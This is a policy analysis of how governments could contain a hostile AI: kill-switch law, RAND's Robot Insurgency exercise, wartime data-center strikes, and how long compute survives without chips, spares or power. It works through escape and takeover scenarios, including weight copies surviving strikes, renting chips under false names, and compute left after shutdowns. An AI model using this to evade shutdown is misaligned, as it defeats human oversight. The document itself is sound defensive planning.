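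Barnett and colleagues also grade how ready various controls on AI are. Inspecting data centers and tracking new chip shipments get the highest grade, which means they face no technical obstacle. Reporting a chip's location through its own hardware gets the lowest, as does monitoring or restricting consumer computers. The controls are therefore readier for an AI running at known sites than for one dispersed across many computers.

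In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarize a 2025 RAND proposal to protect infrastructure with safeguards that would hold however intelligent the attacker was. They start from the premise that even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics and the limits of computation and information theory. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, trying to keep a message secret from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan grows more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, adopt stronger encryption and finally use a one-time pad.

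People are the weak point in any such system, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several people to approve an important action. If each of three approvers had a one-in-ten chance of giving in, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all three would give in would be one in a thousand. But their decisions are probably not independent if all three get their information from the same screen.

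*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more skeptical. It notes that air gaps, which keep a computer off every network, have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection. The commentary also questions whether anyone could put layers of careful people around every weapon, waterworks and power plant, or finish in time if AI advanced quickly. It still argues for trying, partly because the same safeguards would work against human criminals and hostile states.

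Stuxnet got into a supposedly isolated system because people connected devices to it, not because it overcame a physical limit. That supports the RAND argument about fundamental limits, but it also supports the commentary's complaint about ordinary workplaces. A country might maintain such safeguards at a few dozen sites and fail at ten thousand, so it would have to choose the sites before the crisis.

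### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how people might handle such choices in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour meeting, participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One group had eleven officials and no analysts, while another had one official and eleven analysts.

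The first briefing described a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second briefing, set a week later, revealed that AI agents outside anyone's control had launched the attack. They had since spread around the world and begun taking over factories. Their motives were unknown, and they didn't communicate.

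The participants disagreed about who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States would find it very hard to prepare to fight China and seek its cooperation at the same time. The problem would be even worse in the proxy case, because a company or government really would be involved.

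The participants did find a few steps worth taking whoever was to blame: strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Beyond that, participants often didn't know what they could do. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but they weren't sure the government could do it or which machines were most at risk. Lacking a better guide, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which includes broad categories such as energy and food. Many of the robots would be foreign-made, so the government would need help from companies abroad. Some participants wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, and two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

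They also wanted people who could examine an unfamiliar AI quickly, but most of those experts work for private companies. Every group wanted a private channel to the Chinese government and backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems they were counting on to arrange all this. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and participants in both disagreed about whether civilians should destroy suspect machines themselves. Some thought this would help, while others feared losing equipment the country would need.

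The exercise is better evidence of gaps in knowledge than of what would work. RAND had written the scenario beforehand, and no opposing team played the AI. Its analysts were also looking for capabilities and plans that participants wanted, so they were almost certain to end up with a long list. It is stronger evidence that so many experienced people didn't know what the government could shut off, since that uncertainty wasn't written into the scenario. Smith and colleagues proposed running the exercise again with faster attribution or better-protected infrastructure to see how much each would help.

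Larger exercises rehearse parts of the same job. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, has held an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011, most recently in November 2025. Utilities and government agencies practice responding to simulated cyber and physical attacks, using their own staff and emergency plans. Reports on past rounds have recommended that utilities improve their backup communications. For the people who would restore power, GridEx is better practice than a two-hour discussion. But they are practicing how to keep electricity flowing, and deliberately cutting power to a region for weeks would be a different task.

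### Who may order a data center off

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI. The paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can identify. It notes that in a far worse emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

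The white paper describes six responses, in order of severity:

1. The developer or the company using the AI notices the problem.
2. The developer or the cloud provider disconnects the AI from networks or cancels its access to accounts.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The operator of the data center shuts down the building.
5. The government forces network companies to cut the building off.
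6. The utility or the government cuts its electricity.

Different companies control these steps, and some may be unable to help. In the white paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, modifies it and runs it on rented space in somebody else's data center. The original developer has no control over that hardware. If the data center's operator refuses to act, a court could order it to, but that would take time. Cutting the electricity is a weak last resort because backup power kept data centers running when they lost grid power in two recent events.

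*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what officials would need in addition to a signed order. They would have to know where the incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that measure and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check that it had worked. The article's sense of "kill switch" covers both disconnecting one chip and disconnecting a whole data center, which would have very different consequences.

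Two members of Congress introduced an emergency shutdown bill in July 2026 (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). In September, California's governor issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that such proposals leave dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think the proposals pay too much attention to who decides and too little to how to carry out the decision.

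Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place larger data centers under the supervision of the communications regulator, Ofcom. Morgan Lewis' *New UK Cybersecurity Measures for Data Centers and Managed Service Providers* (2025) reports that ministers also planned powers to direct regulated companies during a specific cyber incident. Labour member of Parliament Alex Sobel went further in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which proposed "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems inside them, in an emergency. Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026) reports that in September 2026 members of the House of Lords also called for emergency shutdown powers.

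Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the government refused because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was under development elsewhere. That objection is fair if the AI is dispersed, but much weaker if it is running in one British data center whose operator won't respond.

As of autumn 2026, both countries had proposals, but neither had a law made for the purpose. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the State Council's approval. That would help to isolate an AI, but it does not amount to a power to turn off the computers.

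### What would have to exist beforehand

Most of what these planners and participants wanted would take far longer to arrange than the week between RAND's two briefings. The table lists what a country would need in advance and the cases where it would help most.

| Capability | What it would take | Most useful in |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the AI and finding its machines | Specialists on call, agreements with AI companies, records of where chips are | All four cases |
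| Knowing what to shut off and what to keep running | Surveys of plants and networks, with printed copies | Dispersed and armed cases |
| Disconnecting machines by hand | Physical switches at data centers, network sites and power plants, and in robots; trained crews | Known-site and armed cases |
| Giving a lawful order quickly | Legislation, named officials, contacts at every operator, regular drills | Known-site and proxy cases |
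| Acting together with other governments | Direct lines and agreed procedures, including with rivals | Dispersed and proxy cases |
| Talking without the public networks | Separate equipment and people who can use it | All four cases |
| Living through a shutdown | Stores of food and medicine, backup power, manual controls | Dispersed and armed cases |
| Using AI safely in defense | Isolated computers and models that experts have tested in advance | Dispersed case |
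| Restarting without the AI | Clean software copies, unused routers and servers | Dispersed case |
| Advising the public | Prepared instructions and a way to deliver them | Dispersed and armed cases |

Factories could supply the switches, radios, stores and spare equipment. Legislation, surveys and drills need few materials but a lot of skilled people's time. The agreement with rival governments may be the hardest to get quickly, because each side would first have to believe the other hadn't sent the AI.

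## What wartime strikes on data centers have shown

RAND's players and the planners who studied shutdowns had to guess what would happen after a large data center stopped. Strikes in two wars have since shown some of what happens. In 2026 Iran damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, Russia hit several in Kyiv, and Ukraine hit three that belong to Yandex, a company often called Russia's Google.

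As far as anyone knows, none of these data centers held a hostile AI. Their owners wanted them running again and had money and engineers, so the repair times show roughly how fast a motivated large company can restore a site. A hostile AI might match that speed if it had human staff, whether willing or frightened, but would be much slower without them.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing power by region. Each region has several "availability zones," which Tom's Hardware describes as physically separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. If one zone fails, the others should keep the region running. The Emirates region has three zones.

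On March 1, 2026, something struck a data center in one of them and started a fire. The fire department cut power to the building and its generators while fighting the fire, according to Amazon status messages quoted by 404 Media. Backup generators don't help when people on site have good reason to turn them off. Amazon was still waiting for permission to restore power and expected to need several hours to reconnect the zone.

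Within two days Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its Emirates sites and that another had come down near a site in Bahrain. The damage badly impaired two of the three Emirates zones. The third kept working, but some of its services depended on the other two and were also disrupted.

Even Amazon misjudged the damage in Bahrain at first. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the company's messages, which began on March 2 with a "localized power issue" and a forecast of "many hours." A few hours later, Amazon raised the forecast to at least a day because crews had to repair the building, the cooling and the power systems and make sure it was safe to work there. Amazon then disclosed the drone strikes and listed structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

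Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) cites internal reports that one site lost 14 server racks and that fire suppression caused flooding. Fourteen racks is a small part of a large data center, so water and power loss may well have kept more machines offline than the explosions did.

By the end of April, Amazon expected the repairs to take several months, as Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported. A second Bahrain zone had failed that month, taking the whole region offline. Iranian state media later claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site.

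Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that on September 15 Amazon gave up on data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirates zones, because it could not recover any of it. The company was still working on the other two Emirates zones, including the one that had kept running in March. It promised updates on the Emirates in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or whatever data they could still copy.

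In the first days, before the buildings were repaired, Amazon's engineers changed the software of the company's main storage service so that it could run on the remaining equipment. A hostile AI that could write software might adapt to a partial loss in the same way, and probably faster.

### Data centers in Kyiv

In late September, Russia struck a series of data centers in Kyiv. About 100,000 households lost internet access, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). The Russian Defense Ministry said the sites handled intelligence data for the Ukrainian military, and joked about a "digital detox."

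Two strikes a day apart had different results. On September 25 one damaged a Datagroup data center, but the company said all its services kept running from backup sites. On September 26 another hit a Cosmonova data center, which the company had to shut down, interrupting several television channels. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) notes that both data centers were in office buildings. The September 25 attack killed at least three people in the surrounding district and injured seven, including a child, whereas cutting the power under a court order could have turned off the same machines without hurting anyone.

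Xinhua's *Russia strikes 2 Kiev data centers, missile depot in overnight attack* (2026) reports the Russian ministry's announcement of two more data center strikes on September 29. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said that all infrastructure was at risk and that the country should plan for the worst case.

### Yandex

Ukraine retaliated with drone strikes on Yandex data centers in Sasovo on October 8, in Kaluga on October 9 and near Vladimir on October 11. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely, and Kaluga lost several modules. In four days, the attacks had damaged half of the company's six large sites.

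Russians had trouble using Yandex for taxis, food deliveries, maps, email and payments. Many other companies keep their data with Yandex Cloud, so banks, shops and news sites also had outages. Meduza (2026) reports problems at Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg and with services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. One customer of the payment service wrote, "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food." The company said that the money was safe but couldn't say when people would have it back. Taxi drivers and couriers couldn't withdraw their earnings.

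*Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (*The Insider*, 2026) reports disruption in at least six countries. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or food. Two Russian government systems, which track animal health and pesticides, went into emergency mode, although the agency that runs them blamed a power outage in the Vladimir region.

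Yandex had practiced for the loss of a data center by regularly shutting down one of its six and moving the work to the other five. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* quotes an industry analyst who concluded after the third strike that the company had "run out of spare capacity." Amazon's zones had a similar weakness. Both companies had planned for accidents, which seldom hit two distant buildings in the same week, but an enemy, including a hostile AI, can choose to hit several.

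Repairs depended mostly on equipment. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacements could take up to six months to arrive. Suppliers told the paper that nobody could get many servers before the end of the year. Yandex had agreed with three rivals to take over affected customers quickly, but the industry expected computing capacity to run short and prices to rise.

Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models among other things, were in the damaged data centers. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that they survived unharmed, and by October 26 Yandex had moved all three elsewhere, which took little more than two weeks. These are fairly small machines with older chips, and nobody could move a site like Colossus 2 that fast. But a wrecked data center may still contain working AI hardware, which anyone who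 reaches it can use.

The strikes may also have reduced activity by automated accounts. Cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic fell to 49 percent of its usual level, though others soon disputed that the strikes had reduced it. If the figure is right, this is the closest that hitting data centers came in these events to stopping a dispersed program, and about half of the traffic continued.

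### What survived

On November 10 Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data and that the other 2.84 percent was lost. It attributed the loss to critical equipment damage and to some customers having no backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes.

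EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) notes that Yandex didn't say how it calculated these percentages. If they cover everything in Yandex Cloud, and half of that was at the three damaged sites, those sites lost nearly 6 percent of their data. Even so, the engineers recovered the great majority of the data there. In Bahrain, by contrast, Amazon lost all the data that had no copy elsewhere.

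Large data centers are easy to damage and slow to replace. Drones costing a tiny fraction as much as the sites they hit put those sites out of action for months, and Amazon was still making repairs after half a year. Building a new data center takes longer. Epoch AI finds that the largest take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, even with a steady supply of chips. If a hostile AI were confined to a few known sites, an outage of several months might be enough to defeat it.

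Software survives a strike if a copy exists somewhere else. The customers who lost data had kept it in one place, and a hostile AI that expected an attack would be unlikely to do the same. Its weights would also be much easier to save than a bank's records. One copy is enough to save a model, and the 100,000 terabytes that Yandex's customers lost would have held 64,000 copies of Kimi K3.

The Yandex recovery suggests that even if defenders bombed a known site holding the only copy of the weights, they couldn't be sure they had erased it. Somebody would have to search the ruins for storage drives, whereas crews who took the building intact could remove the drives themselves.

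A copy of a hostile AI that survived a strike would still need chips to run on. Amazon's customers could move their work to data centers on other continents, and Yandex's could move to its rivals, because they could pay and didn't need to hide who they were. A hostile AI would have to rent machines under a false name or break into them, while banks and shops were competing for the same capacity. A shortage of computing power after a strike would therefore slow down the AI as well as its victims.

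### How much computing power would be left

The strikes hit ordinary cloud sites, most of them small by AI industry standards. The computing power that runs the largest models is more concentrated. The 86 sites on Epoch AI's September list had about 44 percent of the world total. By late November the list had grown to 99 sites, which together had room for 15.7 gigawatts of computers.

According to Epoch AI, these were the five with the most computing power:

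| Site | Main user or owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic and Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

Together, these five sites have about 4.85 million H100-equivalents. If they and all the other sites on the September list stopped at the same time, how many copies of a large model could the rest of the world's chips run?

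The answer depends first on the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at around 20 million H100-equivalents. That figure counts chips sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were then running. It is probably too low for autumn 2026, since the stock tripled during 2025. A rough check also suggests a higher total. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If all 99 sites matched that average, they would have about 17 million, and if that were 44 percent of the total, the world would have nearly 40 million. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the other sites have older, less efficient chips and the 99 sites should account for more than 44 percent of the total. The true total is likely between the two estimates.

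The other assumption is that each copy of K3 runs on 32 H100s, or four standard eight-chip servers. About twenty of the chips hold the model's weights, and another dozen provide working memory.

| | If the world total is 20 million | If it is 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| At the 86 listed sites (44 percent) | 8.8 million | 17.6 million |
| Everywhere else (56 percent) | 11.2 million | 22.4 million |
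| Copies of K3 that the rest could run | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Copies if the AI could get 1 percent of the rest | 3,500 | 7,000 |

Each copy can work on dozens of tasks at once, so even the bottom row represents tens of thousands of simultaneous workers. Karnofsky assumed a much lighter model, with ten copies running on each chip, which would make the numbers several hundred times larger. Other factors would make them smaller. Many of the remaining chips are in small groups or have slow connections, their owners are already using them, and an AI that seized a large share would attract attention.

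Stopping every listed site would remove nearly half of the world's AI computing power but leave far more than a dispersed AI needs to keep running. Stopping them would probably do more to prevent the AI from training a stronger successor, which takes a great many closely connected chips.

A government could order many of the listed sites to close instead of attacking them, since at least 37 of the 99 are in five American states (Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa). But Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometers apart as one site, so an order to close one site could close a whole group of buildings, perhaps with several tenants. Closures could also stop services other than AI. Two of the damaged Yandex sites ran ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so shutting them to stop an AI would also have stopped the taxis and the payments.

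### Whether anyone can protect them

A year before the strikes, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, claimed that nobody could affordably protect large AI data centers. The paper predicted that rival states would deter one another from racing to build a superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, a threat that is credible only if data centers stay vulnerable. If the claim about protection is right, it applies equally to a hostile AI's headquarters and to the data centers its opponents rely on.

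The 2026 strikes so far suggest that data centers are hard to protect. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin attributes this to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, but the planners of Stargate UAE, an AI campus in the Emirates, originally wanted ten square miles. A data center also needs much better air defense than a city does. Ukraine stopped 92 percent of the drones in the big Russian raid of September 2025. A city can survive the remaining 8 percent, but a few hits can close a data center for months.

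However, whether protection is affordable depends on what the site is worth. A gigawatt AI data center costs tens of billions of dollars, while a hundred Patriot interceptors would cost about $400 million, around 1 percent of that, and interceptor drones would add almost nothing. Production is the tighter limit. American factories made roughly 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. At that rate, making a hundred for each of Epoch AI's 99 sites would take more than sixteen years, and making enough for five sites would take about ten months. A country could therefore hope to defend the few isolated data centers where it kept trusted AI models, but not the whole industry.

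Distance also protects data centers. Every site damaged in 2026 was within reach of a country at war with the owner's country or its allies, while Iowa and Nebraska are far from any hostile army. Distance would offer less protection in the armed case, where the AI's drones might launch from a factory in the next county.

Martin thinks that governments and companies can reduce the risk, and several are trying. Russian operators have begun buying anti-drone equipment and strengthening the defenses around their outdoor machinery, and they expect to pass the cost on to customers. Russia's digital and defense ministries are also working on the problem, and so is the Ukrainian high command. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates is considering building data centers underground. Thick rock would stop most drones, but digging would take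 time and the site would still have to release its heat at the surface. No public test has yet shown how well any of these defenses works.

Backups and spare sites have worked better. Datagroup lost the use of a building but kept its services running. Yandex now turns on backups by default for every new virtual machine, which customers previously had to do themselves. It is also spreading its cloud over more sites across Russia. This approach suits payments, email and hospital records better than it suits training a giant model, and it requires spare servers, which a country would have to buy before the shortage.

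Dispersal could make a hostile AI harder to stop, though. Yandex is keeping its new locations secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Secrecy is a sensible defense against Ukrainian drones, but anyone trying to contain an AI would need to know where the chips are. If other companies copy Yandex, more of the world's computing power will be at sites that are on no public list. Each national government could keep a confidential register on paper. This would preserve most of the protection, and the people who might one day have to turn the machines off could still find them.

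## How long computing would last without new chips, spare parts or grid power

A copy of a hostile AI that nobody can find still runs on electricity and equipment that wears out. Defenders might hope to outlast it by cutting off chips, spare parts or power. Accidents at chip factories and the fault records of AI companies give a rough idea of how long each cutoff would take to work.

### Why chip factories are fragile

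A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits in layers on discs of silicon called wafers, which it later cuts into chips. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Machines must align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometers, so a tremor too weak to crack a wall can spoil the wafers. Dust or a trace of the wrong chemical can also ruin them, so fabs filter their air constantly and use extremely pure water and gases.

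Fabs also need unbroken power. The chipmaker NXP, which has two plants in Austin, Texas, says that losing electricity, gas or water "even for a fraction of a second" forces staff to recheck all the equipment and product.

Chip production depends on very few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. In late 2026, TSMC had no spare wafers to sell and blamed a shortage of tools from ASML and two American suppliers, as Shilov (2026) reports in *'Remember his face'*. New factories take years to build and bring into production. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

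### What accidents have done

On April 3, 2024, Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years. Chen and Lin, of the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, report that TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment working again within ten hours. Every TSMC fab was back to normal within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). TSMC lost about $92 million after insurance. It had been strengthening its plants against earthquakes since the 1999 quake, as Rogelberg (2024) notes, and this time the power stayed on.

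A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion, compared with NT$3 billion for the previous year's, according to the company's annual report. TSMC found no structural damage but had to scrap wafers. Press estimates ranged from 20,000 wafers, in Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*, to about 60,000 at two plants, in reports that TrendForce collected. Even the highest estimate is less than half a percent of TSMC's annual capacity of roughly 17 million wafers. Normal production resumed within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025).

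Fire did more lasting harm. On March 19, 2021, a fire at a Renesas chip plant in Naka, Japan, burned 11 machines, about 2 percent of those in the building (SemiMedia, 2021). Other companies sent as many as 1,600 people a day to help with repairs (Renesas, 2021), but production still took 29 days to restart, at just under 10 percent of capacity. Renesas hoped to reach full capacity by the end of May but did not do so until June 24, 97 days after the fire (Renesas, *UPDATE 10*, 2021).

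In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze natural gas supplies and forced utilities to cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin. According to DCD, a news site about data centers, Samsung had enough warning to shut down slowly, but the fab still took more than a month to return to full capacity, while Texan data centers got through the storm. DCD later put the damage at 71,000 wafers and $270 million to $360 million. Asia Business Daily's *NXP Resumes Operations at Austin Plant After One Month Halt* reports that NXP's Austin plants were also closed for about a month.

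In late January 2022, contaminated material disrupted two Japanese plants where Kioxia and Western Digital jointly make flash memory, the kind used in storage drives. The plants are hundreds of kilometers apart, but the contamination affected both. Western Digital (2022) put its loss at 6.5 exabytes or more (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Stice, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, estimated that the two companies together lost 13.5 to 14 exabytes, or 8 to 9 percent of the industry's output for the quarter. Both companies promised to restore production as quickly as possible but gave no date.

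In all these accidents, the rest of the industry was intact and eager to help. If suppliers and repair crews were also in trouble, recovery would probably take much longer.

### The helium shortage of 2026

The war in the Gulf disrupted the supply of helium, an essential material that fabs use to carry heat away from wafers. Qatar produces about 30 percent of the world's helium, and it stopped production on March 2, 2026, after Iranian drone attacks. Further strikes did damage that will take years to repair and will cut its annual helium exports by 14 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Taiwan looked especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that fabs were weeks away from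 being affected.

The helium shortage hardly affected chipmakers. TSMC had several suppliers and a reserve stock, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). A large distributor drew on helium stored in a salt cavern in Texas, as Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* describes. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to take about half a percentage point off its profit margin each quarter, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2026).

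A chemist interviewed in November for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any chip plants closing, although helium has no practical substitute. The US government had sold its helium reserve in 2024, so private stocks made up the shortfall. Chip production is easy to interrupt for weeks, but a shortage of one material may not stop it at all.

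### How fast installed chips wear out

Even if every fab closed, the chips already in data centers would keep working. Most are fairly new, because the world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025. Halting production would immediately stop that growth, which would matter to an AI that needed more machines, but the existing stock would take far longer to shrink.

Meta's records allow an estimate of how long. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Faulty chips caused 148 of these and faults in the chips' attached memory caused 72, for a total of 220. The cluster had up to 16,384 H100 chips, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes. The yearly rate is therefore:

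220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.091 faults per chip

If every fault destroyed a chip and the fault rate stayed constant, the share of chips still working after *t* years would be e^(−0.091*t*). Half would have failed after ln 2 ÷ 0.091, or about 7.6 years.

But many such faults are not permanent. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Staff could clear several common kinds of error by resetting the chip or rebooting the server, and replaced chips that kept reporting memory failures. The average server was available 99.5 percent of the time. If many of Meta's 220 faults were of this kind, the half-life of its chips would be well over 7.6 years.

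Newer figures from Meta also suggest that many chips would last for years, though the figures are inconsistent. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job with about 32,000 chips. The equivalent rate for Llama 3, with eight chips per server, is 3.8. Chip and memory faults caused 30 percent of the newer interruptions, which implies that about 3 percent of chips would fail each year and half would still work after 22 years. But the same paper also reports one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips. If chip and memory faults caused 30 percent of those too, the half-life would be back to about eight years.

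Servers can fail for many other reasons, such as a bad drive, cable or power supply. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says engineers cut one cluster's daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, or about 3 percent a month. Network equipment is much more durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that only about one in 2,000 switches at Alibaba had a critical error in a given month.

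The table shows how much would still work without any new parts.

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips fail at the lower 2026 Meta rate | 97% | 85% | 73% | 22 years |
| Chips fail at the Llama 3 rate | 91% | 64% | 40% | 7.6 years |
| Servers fail at 2% a month, no repairs | 78% | 30% | 9% | 2.9 years |
| Servers fail at 5% a month, no repairs | 54% | 5% | Under 1% | 1.1 years |

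The first two rows roughly describe an operator whose technicians can fix servers with good parts from broken ones. The last two describe a site where nobody repairs anything. A hostile AI would be nearer the top of the table if it had technicians and nearer the bottom if it ran alone in a locked building. The ten-year figures are probably optimistic, because all the records come from fairly new machines in well-kept buildings. Old electronics usually fail more often, and pumps and fans may give out before the chips do.

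Spares would run out much sooner than the machines. The team training the K2 model kept four spare servers for the 60 in use and had hardware problems almost every week, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). If each problem had removed a server for good, the spares would have lasted about a month. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover failures. With no repairs, failures at IBM's rates would use up that extra capacity in one to ten months. After that, the number of working machines would fall gradually.

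Training a stronger successor would become difficult sooner than running existing copies. Ordinary training makes every chip work in step, so one failure stops the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting training on 100,000 chips took ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44 percent of the time was productive. They raised this to 80 percent by letting unaffected groups of chips continue, but they had spare servers to replace the broken ones. When chips run separate copies of a model, a failure interrupts only one copy.

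### How long data centers can run without the grid

When the grid fails, batteries keep a data center's computers running for several minutes, and diesel generators normally take over within one minute. The generators must also power the cooling, because densely packed AI chips would overheat within minutes without it. Tanks typically hold enough fuel for one to three days. Operators also arrange for deliveries, but in a wide blackout the fuel depots may have no power either, and hospitals would need deliveries from the same trucks.

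The amount of fuel needed depends on the size of the site. A diesel generator burns about 270 liters for each megawatt-hour. If Colossus 2 in Memphis ran its 1,246 megawatts of computers on diesel, it would need about 240 tanker trucks a day, not counting fuel for cooling. Few sites of that size could rely on diesel for long, and some AI training sites have little backup because a training run can stop and resume later. A ten-megawatt site would need two trucks a day. Running one copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s takes about 40 kilowatts, which a generator on a trailer could supply with around 300 liters of diesel a day.

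On-site gas turbines make the largest data centers harder to shut down by cutting grid power. Developers increasingly install them because a grid connection can take years, and xAI used them to start its first Memphis data center quickly. A site that generates all its own electricity could run through a blackout for as long as gas kept arriving. However, some pipelines use electric compressors, and gas and electricity supplies failed together in the Texas storm. Such a site must also handle sudden changes in its own demand. During Llama 3 training, power use could change by tens of megawatts in an instant when thousands of chips paused together. A large grid can absorb much of that change, but a small private plant needs batteries or other equipment.

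Losing grid power would therefore stop computing within minutes at a site with no working backup, within days at most sites with diesel, and perhaps not at all at a site with its own turbines and a reliable gas pipeline. The chips and stored weights would survive an outage, so the AI could start again when the power returned.

### What would run out first

| What stops | First effect on computing | Serious loss of computing |
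|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Minutes without backup | Hours to days; longer with fuel deliveries or on-site gas |
| Spare parts | Spares gone in one to ten months | One to three years without repairs |
| New chips | Growth stops once chips already made are installed | About eight years or more, if technicians can reuse parts |

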